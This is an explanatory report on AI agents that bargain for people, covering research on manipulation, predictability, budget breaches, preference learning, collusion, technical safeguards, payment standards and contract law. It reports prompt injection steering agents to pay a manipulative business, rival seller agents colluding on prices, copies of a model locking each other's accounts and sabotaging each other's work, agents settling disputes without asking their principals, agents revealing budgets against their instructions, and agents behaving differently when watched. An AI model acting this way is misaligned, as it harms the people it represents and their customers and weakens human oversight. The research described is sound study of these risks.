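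Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put four kinds of manipulative content in their descriptions: false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and prompt injection. None of it had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the first three kinds, but GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did not. False credentials and invented popularity worked particularly well on the two small models. Prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats another party's text as an instruction, did the most damage. It often led GPT-4o and the two small models to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

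An agent can resist a false claim without checking it. If it ignores every award a restaurant mentions, it can't fall for a fake award, but it also passes over restaurants with real ones. The manipulation was in the businesses' descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent resists a counterpart that adapts its story over several rounds of negotiation.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The pattern of stronger models resisting manipulation better has partly held since then, judging by the wide gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in the Christmas-gift test of November 2026.

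### Why predictability is a weakness

A counterpart that can predict what an agent will accept doesn't need to deceive it. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well software can make this prediction from a few games played by an unfamiliar agent.

The agents to be predicted came from a student contest in December 2025, in which 34 teams competed for $2,000. All the teams used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but wrote their own prompts, rules and control software, which produced 91 versions. In one game the agents divided a sum of money, and in the other they haggled over the price of an item.

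To predict an agent's decision, software first records the state of the game, such as the round and the offers so far, as a row in a table. A small language model then reads the conversation and predicts what the agent will do. The researchers discard this answer but add the model's internal activity to the row, because it contains useful information that the answer leaves out. Finally, a statistical model compares the row with decisions by 13 other language models and with up to 16 earlier games by the same agent.

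Shapira and colleagues measured how well the method distinguishes offers the agent will accept from those it will reject, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With none of the agent's earlier games to learn from, the method scored 0.67 when the agents divided money and 0.81 when they haggled over an item. With 16 earlier games, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.85. The method could also predict the agent's next offer, with a typical error of $473 when the agents divided $10,000. That would be about $2 on the $40 surplus in the running example.

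Much of the haggling was predictable before the software had seen the agent. Removing the state of the game lowered the prediction score for haggling from 0.83 to 0.62 in one version of the method, while removing a general summary of the dialogue made little difference. Simply asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict the decision produced scores six or seven points lower than the best version of the method.

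To see how a buyer could profit, suppose the buyer in the running example can make one final offer. Its expected gain is the chance that the seller accepts, multiplied by the difference between $100 and the offer. The chances in the table are invented.

| Offer | Average seller accepts | Buyer's expected gain | This seller accepts | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 20% | $6.00 | 50% | $15.00 |
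| $75 | 45% | $11.25 | 90% | $22.50 |
| $80 | 70% | $14.00 | 95% | $19.00 |
| $85 | 95% | $14.25 | 99% | $14.85 |

A buyer should offer $85 if it knows only how the average seller behaves, but $75 if it has learned how this seller behaves. If the seller accepts the lower offer, its gain falls from $25 to $15, even though the buyer has not lied and the seller's agent has not broken any rules.

Shapira and colleagues tested only the predictions, so we don't know how much an agent could earn by using them. Better predictions could also help both sides by preventing offers that lead to an impasse. But one side may be able to predict better than the other. A large retailer could meet the same popular shopping agent thousands of times, while each customer sees only their own few purchases. A retailer that knows which model and instructions the agent uses could also rehearse against a copy. An agent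 could make itself harder to predict by varying its concessions at random, but it would then sometimes refuse an offer its principal would have accepted.

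## Do agents do what the people they represent want?

Most agents usually stay within numerical limits in their instructions. They are more likely to fail the people they represent by paying too much within those limits, or by acting on a poor understanding of what those people want.

In the running example, a buyer's agent with a $100 maximum could pay $105, which breaks the limit. It could pay $98 to a seller that would have taken $75, which respects the limit but is bad bargaining. Or it could bargain well and pay $70 for an item with the wrong plug, because nobody told it which country the buyer lives in. Checking the price against the limit would stop only the $105 purchase.

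### Fifty products and five budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured both limit violations and bad bargaining by agents. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs, which are often not public. They randomly chose 50 of the products for the experiment.

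Both agents were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost and only the buyer was given its budget. The buyer was told to get the lowest price it could, accept only deals within the budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller was told to make as much profit as possible and never sell below cost. The buyer made the first offer, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. After every round, GPT-4o recorded the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted, refused or was still negotiating.

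Nine models played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. With 81 pairings, 50 products and five budgets, that makes 20,250 negotiations. For an item with a retail price of $100 and a wholesale cost of $60, the five budgets would be:

- $120, which is 20% above the retail price
- $100, the retail price
- $80, halfway between the retail price and the cost
- $60, the cost
- $48, which is 20% below the cost

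If the buyer's budget is $48, no price is acceptable to both sides, so the agents should walk away. A deal at $54 would be above the buyer's budget and below the seller's minimum.

### How often agents broke their limits

The rates below cover all five budgets.

| | Exceeded its budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
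| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so all the overspending affected buyers with the three lower budgets. If each budget counts equally in the averages, Qwen2.5-7B overspent about 20% of the time at those budgets. Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 overspent in more than 10% of cases, which doesn't match its overall rate but would fit the three lower budgets alone.

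Most sellers broke their limits more often when the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost. Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time at that budget. o4-mini occasionally did too, though it never sold below cost at the other four budgets. A buyer that keeps to such a budget can't cover the seller's cost, so the seller can protect its principal only by ending the negotiation.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, o3 got the best prices in both roles, yet it exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's low rate is surprising, because it often accepted loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's supply chain. This is probably because an agent that respects a stated budget may still break a limit it has to calculate. Zhu and colleagues' buyers only had to compare a price with a number in their instructions, while the supply-chain buyers had to work out how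 much the goods would bring in.

Some of the smaller rates may reflect errors by GPT-4o, which could mistake a polite reply for an acceptance. Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions plain, and firmer wording would probably have prevented some of these breaches, as it did for Deng and colleagues. All nine models are now old, and the newer flagships in Liang and Xu's main experiment accepted no loss-making contracts.

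### Paying too much within the budget

Some buyers paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, despite their instructions. The seller then based its offers on that number, even when it was higher than the retail price, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

Suppose the item in the running example has a retail price of $100 and the buyer's agent has a budget of $120. If the agent mentions its budget, it may pay $110. Checking the price against the budget would miss the overpayment, but checking it against the retail price would catch it. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way, while the other four models did so at least occasionally.

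A large budget also made buyers bargain less. The average discount from the retail price varied by almost nine percentage points across budgets. Part of that gap exists because a buyer that keeps to a budget of $80 can't pay $95. But Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with a budget at or above the retail price also tended to accept an offer as soon as it came within the budget, although they had instructions to get the lowest price possible.

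The agents seem to have treated the budget as an acceptable price, when it was only the most they were allowed to pay. A principal could respond by understating the budget. In the running example, a buyer who states $85 will never pay $95, but will lose the deal if the seller refuses to go below $88. Giving the agent a target price separate from its true limit avoids this problem, as long as the agent doesn't confuse the two.

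Other buyers kept bargaining. Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation a deadlock if it reaches 30 rounds with neither a deal nor a clear refusal. Deadlocks were most common among weak buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. For the principal, a deadlock wastes time and computing power but is better than a purchase above the budget.

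### What a weak agent costs its principal

To measure how much money bad bargaining costs, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which seven pairs of agents all reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models were the weak ones.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | baseline |
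| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% |

The study describes the 14.13% as a loss of earnings for the seller, but it is a fall in the sale price, and profit would fall by more. If a product retails for $100 and costs the seller $60, a 6.11% discount leaves a profit of $33.89, and a 17.35% discount leaves $22.65, about a third less.

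The 2% penalty for buyers can also cut their gain by about half. If the item is worth $100 to the buyer, DeepSeek-R1 gains $6.11 for its principal and GPT-3.5 gains $2.99. The 2% that Stanford HAI reported for weaker agents almost certainly comes from this comparison, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The average price in these cases was about $1.4 million, so the price changes mostly reflect home sales rather than electronics. The comparison also leaves out failed negotiations. This matters for sellers because the weak ones closed many deals at thin margins, while GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per deal but closed few. GPT-4.1 best balanced profit per deal with the number of deals closed, and earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

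The choice of seller model affected prices more than the choice of buyer model did. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

Zhu and colleagues also compared different sizes of model within the same family, which Bergemann and colleagues' tournament did not do. They used six versions of Qwen2.5 with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The larger versions generally got better prices in both roles, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1. Scale therefore seems to help, at least among older open models.

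### What an agent learns in five minutes

All these agents had the clear goal of getting the best price for a named product. People's real wishes are harder to write down. In *Project Swap* (September 2026), Anthropic tested how well agents learn them.

Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and an agent then tried to swap their book for one they would enjoy on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with the agent's.

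The agent and its principal agreed on which of two books was better for an average of 61% of the pairs that could be made from ten books. Guessing would have got 50% right. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got about two pairs in five wrong.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Suppose a participant gets 10 points of enjoyment from one book and 4 from another. An agent that always gets the book it seeks, but correctly identifies the participant's favorite only 61% of the time, gives the participant an average of 0.61 × 10 + 0.39 × 4 = 7.66 points. An agent that knows the participant's taste but has to settle for the other book in one swap out of five gives an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points. The second agent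 would have to settle for the other book in 39% of its swaps to do as badly as the first.

The real loss could be smaller than this, because the 61% figure counts every mistake the same. Agents are probably wrong most often when choosing between books the person likes almost equally, and those mistakes matter little.

Missing information is also hard to notice during a negotiation. Two agents can swap books, each believing that its principal has gained, and both be wrong even though neither broke an instruction or bargained badly. In a sale, a principal can at least set a maximum price, but that doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong item. In Anthropic's earlier Project Deal, an agent made this kind of mistake when it bought a second identical snowboard.

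Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times to compare models and instructions, and the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. But even a better model can't act on a preference that the person it represents never mentioned, so upgrading the agent may not fix this larger problem.

The instructions still had some effect. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian article based on Financial Times reporting, agents told to be as tough as possible got slightly better results. More cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everyone would get a book.

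Whether those cooperative agents failed their principals depends on what the principals wanted. Someone trading with colleagues may prefer a slightly worse book to leaving a colleague with none. One participant in Anthropic's Project Deal wanted an agent that bargained like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* recounts that another let Claude buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Neither result would count as a success if measured by surplus share, although both agents did what they were asked. Someone selling a car to a stranger probably doesn't want their agent to make sacrifices for the buyer.

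An agent could learn more by asking more questions, but people use agents partly to avoid that work. In a chapter on agents in digital markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe a trade-off between better decisions and less effort. A second five-minute interview may not be worth the mistakes it prevents on a $12 purchase, but it clearly would be for a house or a job.

An agent could also check with the person it represents before closing a deal. The Insider reports that Anthropic is asking lawyers when an agent should seek its user's approval and how insistent it should be. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents negotiate differently when their user is present, so experiments in which nobody can intervene may not predict what supervised agents would do.

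### How differences between people carry over

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra studied an experimental market in which people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. According to Qian and colleagues' summary of the study, results varied more when agents negotiated than when people negotiated with each other. People's differences had passed into the prompts, so having a few models negotiate for everyone may not make people's results more alike.

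The MIT competition also suggests this, since its agents all ran on the same model but got very different results. One possible reason is that a person who is haggling badly can notice and change tactics, while a prompt stays the same throughout the negotiation.

This variation could be good or bad for the principals. If one person wants the lowest price and another wants a quick sale, faithful agents should get them different deals. But if both want the lowest price and only one knows how to ask for it, that person will get a better price because of their skill at writing prompts. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask people before the negotiation what they want and compare their answers with the results, as Anthropic did with the book rankings.

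These findings don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's conclusion that the model matters more than the instructions. Which matters more depends on how much the models differ and how much the instructions differ.

### Do opposed agents favour each other?

If both sides use the same model, the two agents might cooperate with each other at their principals' expense. But if one agent gives way on price within the range both principals would accept, that only moves money from one principal to the other. To hurt both, the agents would have to close a deal they should have abandoned, or agree on poor terms in a contract that covers several issues.

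The tournaments show no sign that a model selling to a copy of itself gives the copy a better price. If it did, the price would be lower than the model's separate scores as buyer and seller predict. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the price was about as predicted for both o3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both copies could still be bargaining less hard than usual, because if they did so equally, the effects on price would cancel out.

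Copies tend to act alike, which can look like cooperation. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their version of the code the same name. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

An agent can also help the other side unintentionally by believing what it says. Anthropic had Claude models make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied, and the models had no warning that any scout might. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful model could catch the liar by comparing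 them. A buyer's agent often has no source except the seller, which makes lies harder to catch.

The same report found clear collusion between rival sellers. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10, and each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. In theory, each seller gains by charging slightly less than the others, so the price falls until it is close to 10. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Exact matching alone would not prove collusion, since sellers that compete fully also end up at the same price.

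The colluding sellers served their own principals at their customers' expense, which is a different problem from an agent betraying its principal. Collusion matters to negotiation because a buyer's agent can usually threaten to go to another seller. In the running example, several sellers with costs of $60 should compete until the price is not much above $60. If they all hold out for $95, the threat is worthless, even if the buyer's agent bargains perfectly.

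Another of Anthropic's experiments gave agents incompatible instructions, which is closer to negotiating for opposed parties. Three copies of one Claude model had orders to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Although they were copies of the same model, they assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

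Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts with each model, and how they ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most of those between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. In many of the truces, the agents removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. The principals might well have wanted that, since only one of the three instructions could succeed. Negotiators usually have easier options, such as splitting the difference on price or dealing with someone else.

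In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, the agents settled the matter themselves. They held a contest over which language produced the fastest program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. In a sale, this would be like two agents choosing an arbitrator and accepting the price it set, without asking either principal. The agents still took sides during this process. The agent assigned the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win.

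## Which technical safeguards limit bad deals?

The most dependable safeguards take decisions away from the language model. Ordinary software can set the prices or block any offer that breaks the principal's limits. Both methods can rule out forbidden prices, but neither guarantees that an allowed price is a good one. In simulations, researchers have tested price-setting software and fixed rules for the conversation. Signed payment authorisations exist as draft standards, and plans to redesign whole markets are still proposals.

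### Letting a formula set the price

An agent that chooses its own prices may concede too quickly, break a limit or give in to a manipulative message. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a system in which a formula sets every price and the language model handles only the wording.

The system is for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry other firms' goods and earn more when they pay those companies less. For each load, the broker's pricing software supplies a minimum rate m, a target rate g and a maximum. In round t of ten, the broker offers

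m + (t/10)^(1/b) × (g − m),

where b is 3 divided by the percentage by which the target exceeds the minimum. The table shows the offers for three loads with a minimum rate of $2,000.

| | Target $2,020 (b = 3) | Target $2,060 (b = 1) | Target $2,150 (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $2,009 | $2,006 | $2,000 |
| Round 2 | $2,012 | $2,012 | $2,003 |
| Round 3 | $2,013 | $2,018 | $2,007 |
| Round 10 | $2,020 | $2,060 | $2,150 |

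When there is little money to gain, the broker moves two thirds of the way to its target by round three, because finding a truck matters more than a few dollars. When there is more to gain, it moves only 5% of the way by then. The broker accepts any rate no higher than its own next offer.

Fuel prices can change the target during a negotiation. Suppose the target rises from $2,060 to $2,150 before round four. The formula raises offers more slowly when the gap is wider, so it now gives $2,015, which is less than the $2,018 the broker has already offered. Taking back an offer looks like bad faith, so the software skips to the first round on the new schedule that gives at least $2,018. That is round five, and the broker offers $2,027. If the target instead falls below the last offer, the broker repeats that offer.

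Nguyen and colleagues ran 115,125 simulated negotiations, but only 9,000 of them involved a language model. In 2,250 of those, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, replaced the formula as the broker and faced scripted trucking companies. The model reached agreement 69.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the formula, but the difference was not significant. In completed deals, the formula kept 69.0% of the range between the broker's minimum and maximum rates, compared with 64.2% for the model. If each impasse is counted as zero, the shares are almost identical, at 44% for the formula and 45% for the model.

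The formula matched a small model with almost no computation. It never took back an offer, while the model did so 2.64 times per negotiation, but the model's instructions included no rule against this. The model was also told that losing a load costs more than paying a slightly higher rate, which probably explains some of the difference in savings.

The formula lost many deals with stubborn counterparts. It reached agreement with the most stubborn scripted company only 4.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the model. A broker with goods waiting in a warehouse might therefore prefer the model. Simpler formulas with a fixed b also did slightly better in the larger test, averaging 46% to 48% of the range against 45%. They sometimes took back offers, which might have made real truckers walk away, but this did little harm in the test because four of the five scripted companies followed their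 own schedules.

A fixed schedule is also easy to exploit. The broker kept 67% of the range against a scripted company that barely moved until after round seven, compared with 81% against one that conceded steadily. A trucking company that deals with the same broker every week could learn to delay its concessions.

In these tests, the broker's side used no language model and sent the formula's offers in template messages, so the results are evidence only about the pricing rule, not the full system. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the system resists prompt injection because the pricing software never reads the other side's messages. But the full system still has to turn a message like "I could do $2,100 if you cover the fuel" into a number, and a model doing this could get it wrong. A model that writes the messages could also promise terms that the formula didn't produce.

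### Checking every offer before it goes out

Software can limit the damage from such mistakes by checking each offer against the mandate. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which deals with budgets for computing rather than purchases, describes limits in a prompt as "best-effort" because an agent may ignore them. It pairs them with an outside monitor that acts after each step, stopping the agent if it has broken a limit. In a negotiation, however, the check has to come before the message goes out, because the counterpart may accept at once.

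Suppose a principal wants a bicycle for at most $500, including delivery. The agent can chat freely, but it has to submit every offer or acceptance on a form with separate fields for the price, delivery and fees. Software adds these up and sends the form only if the total is within the budget.

| What the agent tries to do | Total | What a simple budget check does |
|---|---|---|
| Offer $450 plus $30 for delivery | $480 | Sends it |
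| Accept $480 plus $35 for delivery | $515 | Blocks it |
| Accept $495 for a bicycle that shops sell for $430 | $495 | Sends it |
| Offer $300 to a second seller while the $480 offer is still open | $780 | Sends it, unless the software counts open offers |
| Write "my budget is $500" in the chat | No offer | Sends it, unless the software also reads the chat |

This check would have blocked all the overspending that Zhu and colleagues measured. To stop the $495 purchase, the software also needs to check the shop price.

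Leaks of the true limit are harder to block, because software can easily find "$500" in a message but might miss "half a thousand". It is safer to keep the limit in the software and give the model only a target, since the model can't reveal a number it hasn't been given.

The check is fast and takes little computing power, but a strict limit can block a good deal. If the bicycle is worth $600 to the principal and the seller won't go below $505, a $500 limit blocks the purchase and the principal loses a $95 gain. The software could ask the principal about offers slightly above the limit instead of rejecting them.

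Liu, Chen and colleagues used a similar check on the seller in their training experiment but didn't test its effect. Still, a correctly written check works the same way whichever model is bargaining, so it needs much less testing than a prompt does.

### Fixing the rules of the conversation

Each party's own software can check only that party's agent. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a program that sits between the two agents and checks messages from both. It would extend Google's Agent2Agent protocol.

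Under the proposal, each offer has to state its turn number, terms and deadline in a fixed format. The program returns any message that breaks a firm rule, for example by changing the deadline. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, the program delivers it with a warning.

One proposed rule would bar an agent from making concessions two turns in a row without giving a reason. This would get in the way of ordinary haggling, where a seller might come down from $120 to $110 and then to $100. The freight formula also makes consecutive concessions in nearly every round.

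Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea with two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each negotiating with a copy of itself. In the basic version of the task, the agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent got 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the other got the reverse. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, they get 200 points each. If they split both goods evenly, they get 150 each, an efficiency of 75%.

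The table shows average efficiency over 30 negotiations, with impasses counted as zero.

| | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the fixed format rather than the checks. Every negotiation in that format ended in a deal, compared with 90% and 93% in free conversation. But the true gain is smaller, because the scoring software missed some agreements. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 conversations scored as failures and found that two had ended in a deal.

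They say their most robust finding is that the checks made results more consistent. With Llama 3.1, the standard deviation of efficiency fell from 15.2 to 8.3 points. With Llama 4 Scout, it fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be chance. They didn't measure how much time the checks added. A third task, in which three agents had to share out five jobs, succeeded in only one of 24 attempts and was too badly flawed to provide any evidence about the safeguard.

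A fixed procedure can also reduce the need for bargaining skill. In another test, three agents submitted sealed bids for an item worth 40, 65 and 90 to them. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In such an auction, an agent's best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. An agent that values the item at 90 gains nothing by bidding 70. It would still pay 65 if the next-highest bid were 65, and it would lose to a rival that bid 80. If it bid 100, it could win against a bid of 95 and pay 5 more than the item is worth to it.

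The agent with the highest value won every auction. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 all 30 times, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Its mistakes did no harm against these rivals, but could have against closer ones. A well-designed procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well.

The checks can't verify what a deal is worth to either side. If the seller in the running example claims that its item cost $80 when it cost $60, the message can still have the right format, turn number and deadline. In a sealed-bid auction, cryptography can prove that a bidder didn't change its bid after seeing the others, but not that the bid was honest. If the agents could exchange only numbers, as in one of Liang and Xu's experiments, the seller couldn't make the false claim, but it could still ask for an inflated price.

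Cryptography can help with facts that a third party can confirm. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, suggests signed digital certificates for an agent's track record. These would help a buyer's agent tell a real award from an invented one, if it trusts the issuer. The paper also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer could use one to prove that it has $85 for a purchase without showing its $100 budget. But a seller might then ask for proof that the buyer has $95, so the buyer's agent should refuse to prove that it has more than it is offering.

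### Human approval and signed payments

A person who reviews a deal before approving it can catch mistakes that software would miss, such as a bicycle in the wrong size. People are worse at spotting a bad price. In Anthropic's market, participants with weaker agents rated their deals as just as fair as participants with stronger agents did. Approval also takes time, and the seller may find another buyer before the principal replies.

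A principal can limit this cost by checking only purchases above a certain price. Suppose a check takes $1 worth of the principal's time, 3% of deals contain a mistake that the check would catch, and each mistake costs 20% of the price. A check then saves 0.6% of the price on average, so checking is worthwhile for purchases above about $167. The software also needs to add up related purchases, or an agent could spend $450 in three payments of $150 without approval.

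The merchant needs a way to know that the principal gave permission. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets secure-login standards, points out that current payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. In April 2026, the alliance announced work on standards for purchases by agents. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will review two contributions: Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, a system from Mastercard and Google for recording what a user approved.

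The current AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to authorise a purchase. If the user is present, the merchant signs a final checkout with the items and price, and the user reviews and signs it. A cryptographic fingerprint links the user's signature to that exact checkout, so if someone later changed the price from $480 to $500, the fingerprint would no longer match.

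A user who will be absent at checkout signs constraints in advance, such as a budget of $500 and the card the agent may use. The agent can then sign the final checkout. The merchant and the companies that handle the payment use ordinary code to check that the checkout meets the constraints. The specification also forbids using a language model to run the screen where the user signs, so a manipulated agent can't fake the user's consent there.

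This protects the user more against unauthorised purchases than against bad bargains. The $495 bicycle that shops sell for $430 would pass every check. The agent also drafts the constraints, so if it misunderstands what the user wants and the user signs without reading them, the user will authorise the mistake.

A merchant that learns a customer's budget could use it in the next negotiation. Under AP2, agents are supposed to reveal only the constraints that each party needs to check. Payment limits go to the companies that handle the payment, so a large marketplace that processes its own payments could see its customers' limits.

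Budgets that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look fine to the merchant, even when the fourth takes the total over $300. EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework on 1 September that would let merchants and card companies check a shared record of what the consumer authorised. It asked for comments by the end of that month.

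All of this is at an early stage. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 still has a pre-release version number. AP2's website predicts that users will start truly delegating purchases to agents "in the near future". Sample code exists, but we can't tell from it how many bad purchases the system would prevent.

### Equal agents and auctions

A principal with a weak agent can use all these safeguards and still get a worse price than one with a strong agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a cycle in which wealthy people buy better agents and those agents make them wealthier. They propose changing the market so that an agent's skill matters less.

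One proposed safeguard is based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents use it to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or access to data. The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and their agents want the same hotel room, which is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben. The agents can avoid haggling by bidding those amounts in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Ana gets the room for 40 credits and keeps 60, and Ben keeps all 100. Ana's room and credits are worth 130 to her, so she wouldn't swap with Ben. They would be worth 100 to Ben, the same as what he has, so he has no reason to envy her.

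Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more effectively, as Llama 4 Scout did in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction. An agent also has to know that the room is worth 70 credits to Ana, and Anthropic's book-swapping experiment suggests that agents often misjudge such preferences. People without agents would need some other way to take part. An auction is also little help in a sale with one buyer and one seller, the situation in most bargaining experiments.

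Critics could object that equalising agents would weaken useful competition, because companies would have less reason to build a better agent if it no longer got its user a better deal. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic-control study in which decentralised competition was essential to the best overall result. They also note that a fair division can produce a lower total benefit than the highest possible.

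The loss from requiring a fair deal depends on what counts as fair. In Albayaydh and Zhao's task, splitting each good evenly loses 100 of the 400 available points. Giving each agent the good it values more loses none, and is also fair because both get 200 points.

The best reply to the objection is that competition over haggling skill is worth much less than competition over products. When the two sides negotiate only over price, a better agent mostly moves money from one to the other, as in Anthropic's market. Auctions would still reward sellers for lower costs and better goods. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend open standards that let agents from any company trade with each other, which should make it easier for new companies to compete.

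The reply is weaker for contracts with several terms, because a better agent may find trades that benefit both sides. Giving everyone access to a capable agent would preserve the gains that holding back the best agents would lose. But someone would have to pay for that access, and better models cost more to run.

Tomašev and colleagues have not tested any of these market designs. They recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as letting agents allocate water in a single farming district.

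## Who is bound by the deal, and who answers for what the agent said?

Suppose a buyer tells her agent to spend at most $500 on a used bicycle. The shop selling it has its own agent, which says the frame has never been damaged, although it cracked in a crash and a mechanic welded it. The buyer's agent agrees to pay $540, and the buyer learns about the price and the weld when the bicycle arrives.

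In most of the United States, the buyer has a contract, and she probably can't escape it just because her agent overspent. She has a much better claim based on the false statement about the frame, and the shop can't avoid that claim by blaming its software. The law is less clear about tricks that would fool an agent but not a person.

### Is there a contract?

Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the U.S. states, approved the Act in 1999, before language models existed. The Act binds nobody until a state adopts it, but every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*,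 for example, states the rule in the same words.

The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. A machine has no intentions, but the commissioners explain in their official comments that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. The buyer therefore can't argue that there is no contract because she never saw the offer. The commissioners also foresaw that artificial intelligence might let agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

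Two newer texts start from the same idea. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators in 2025. The model law explicitly covers systems whose output nobody can predict exactly, which includes language models. In April 2025, the European Law Institute, a non-profit that drafts proposals for legislation, adopted model rules for AI assistants that buy for consumers (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

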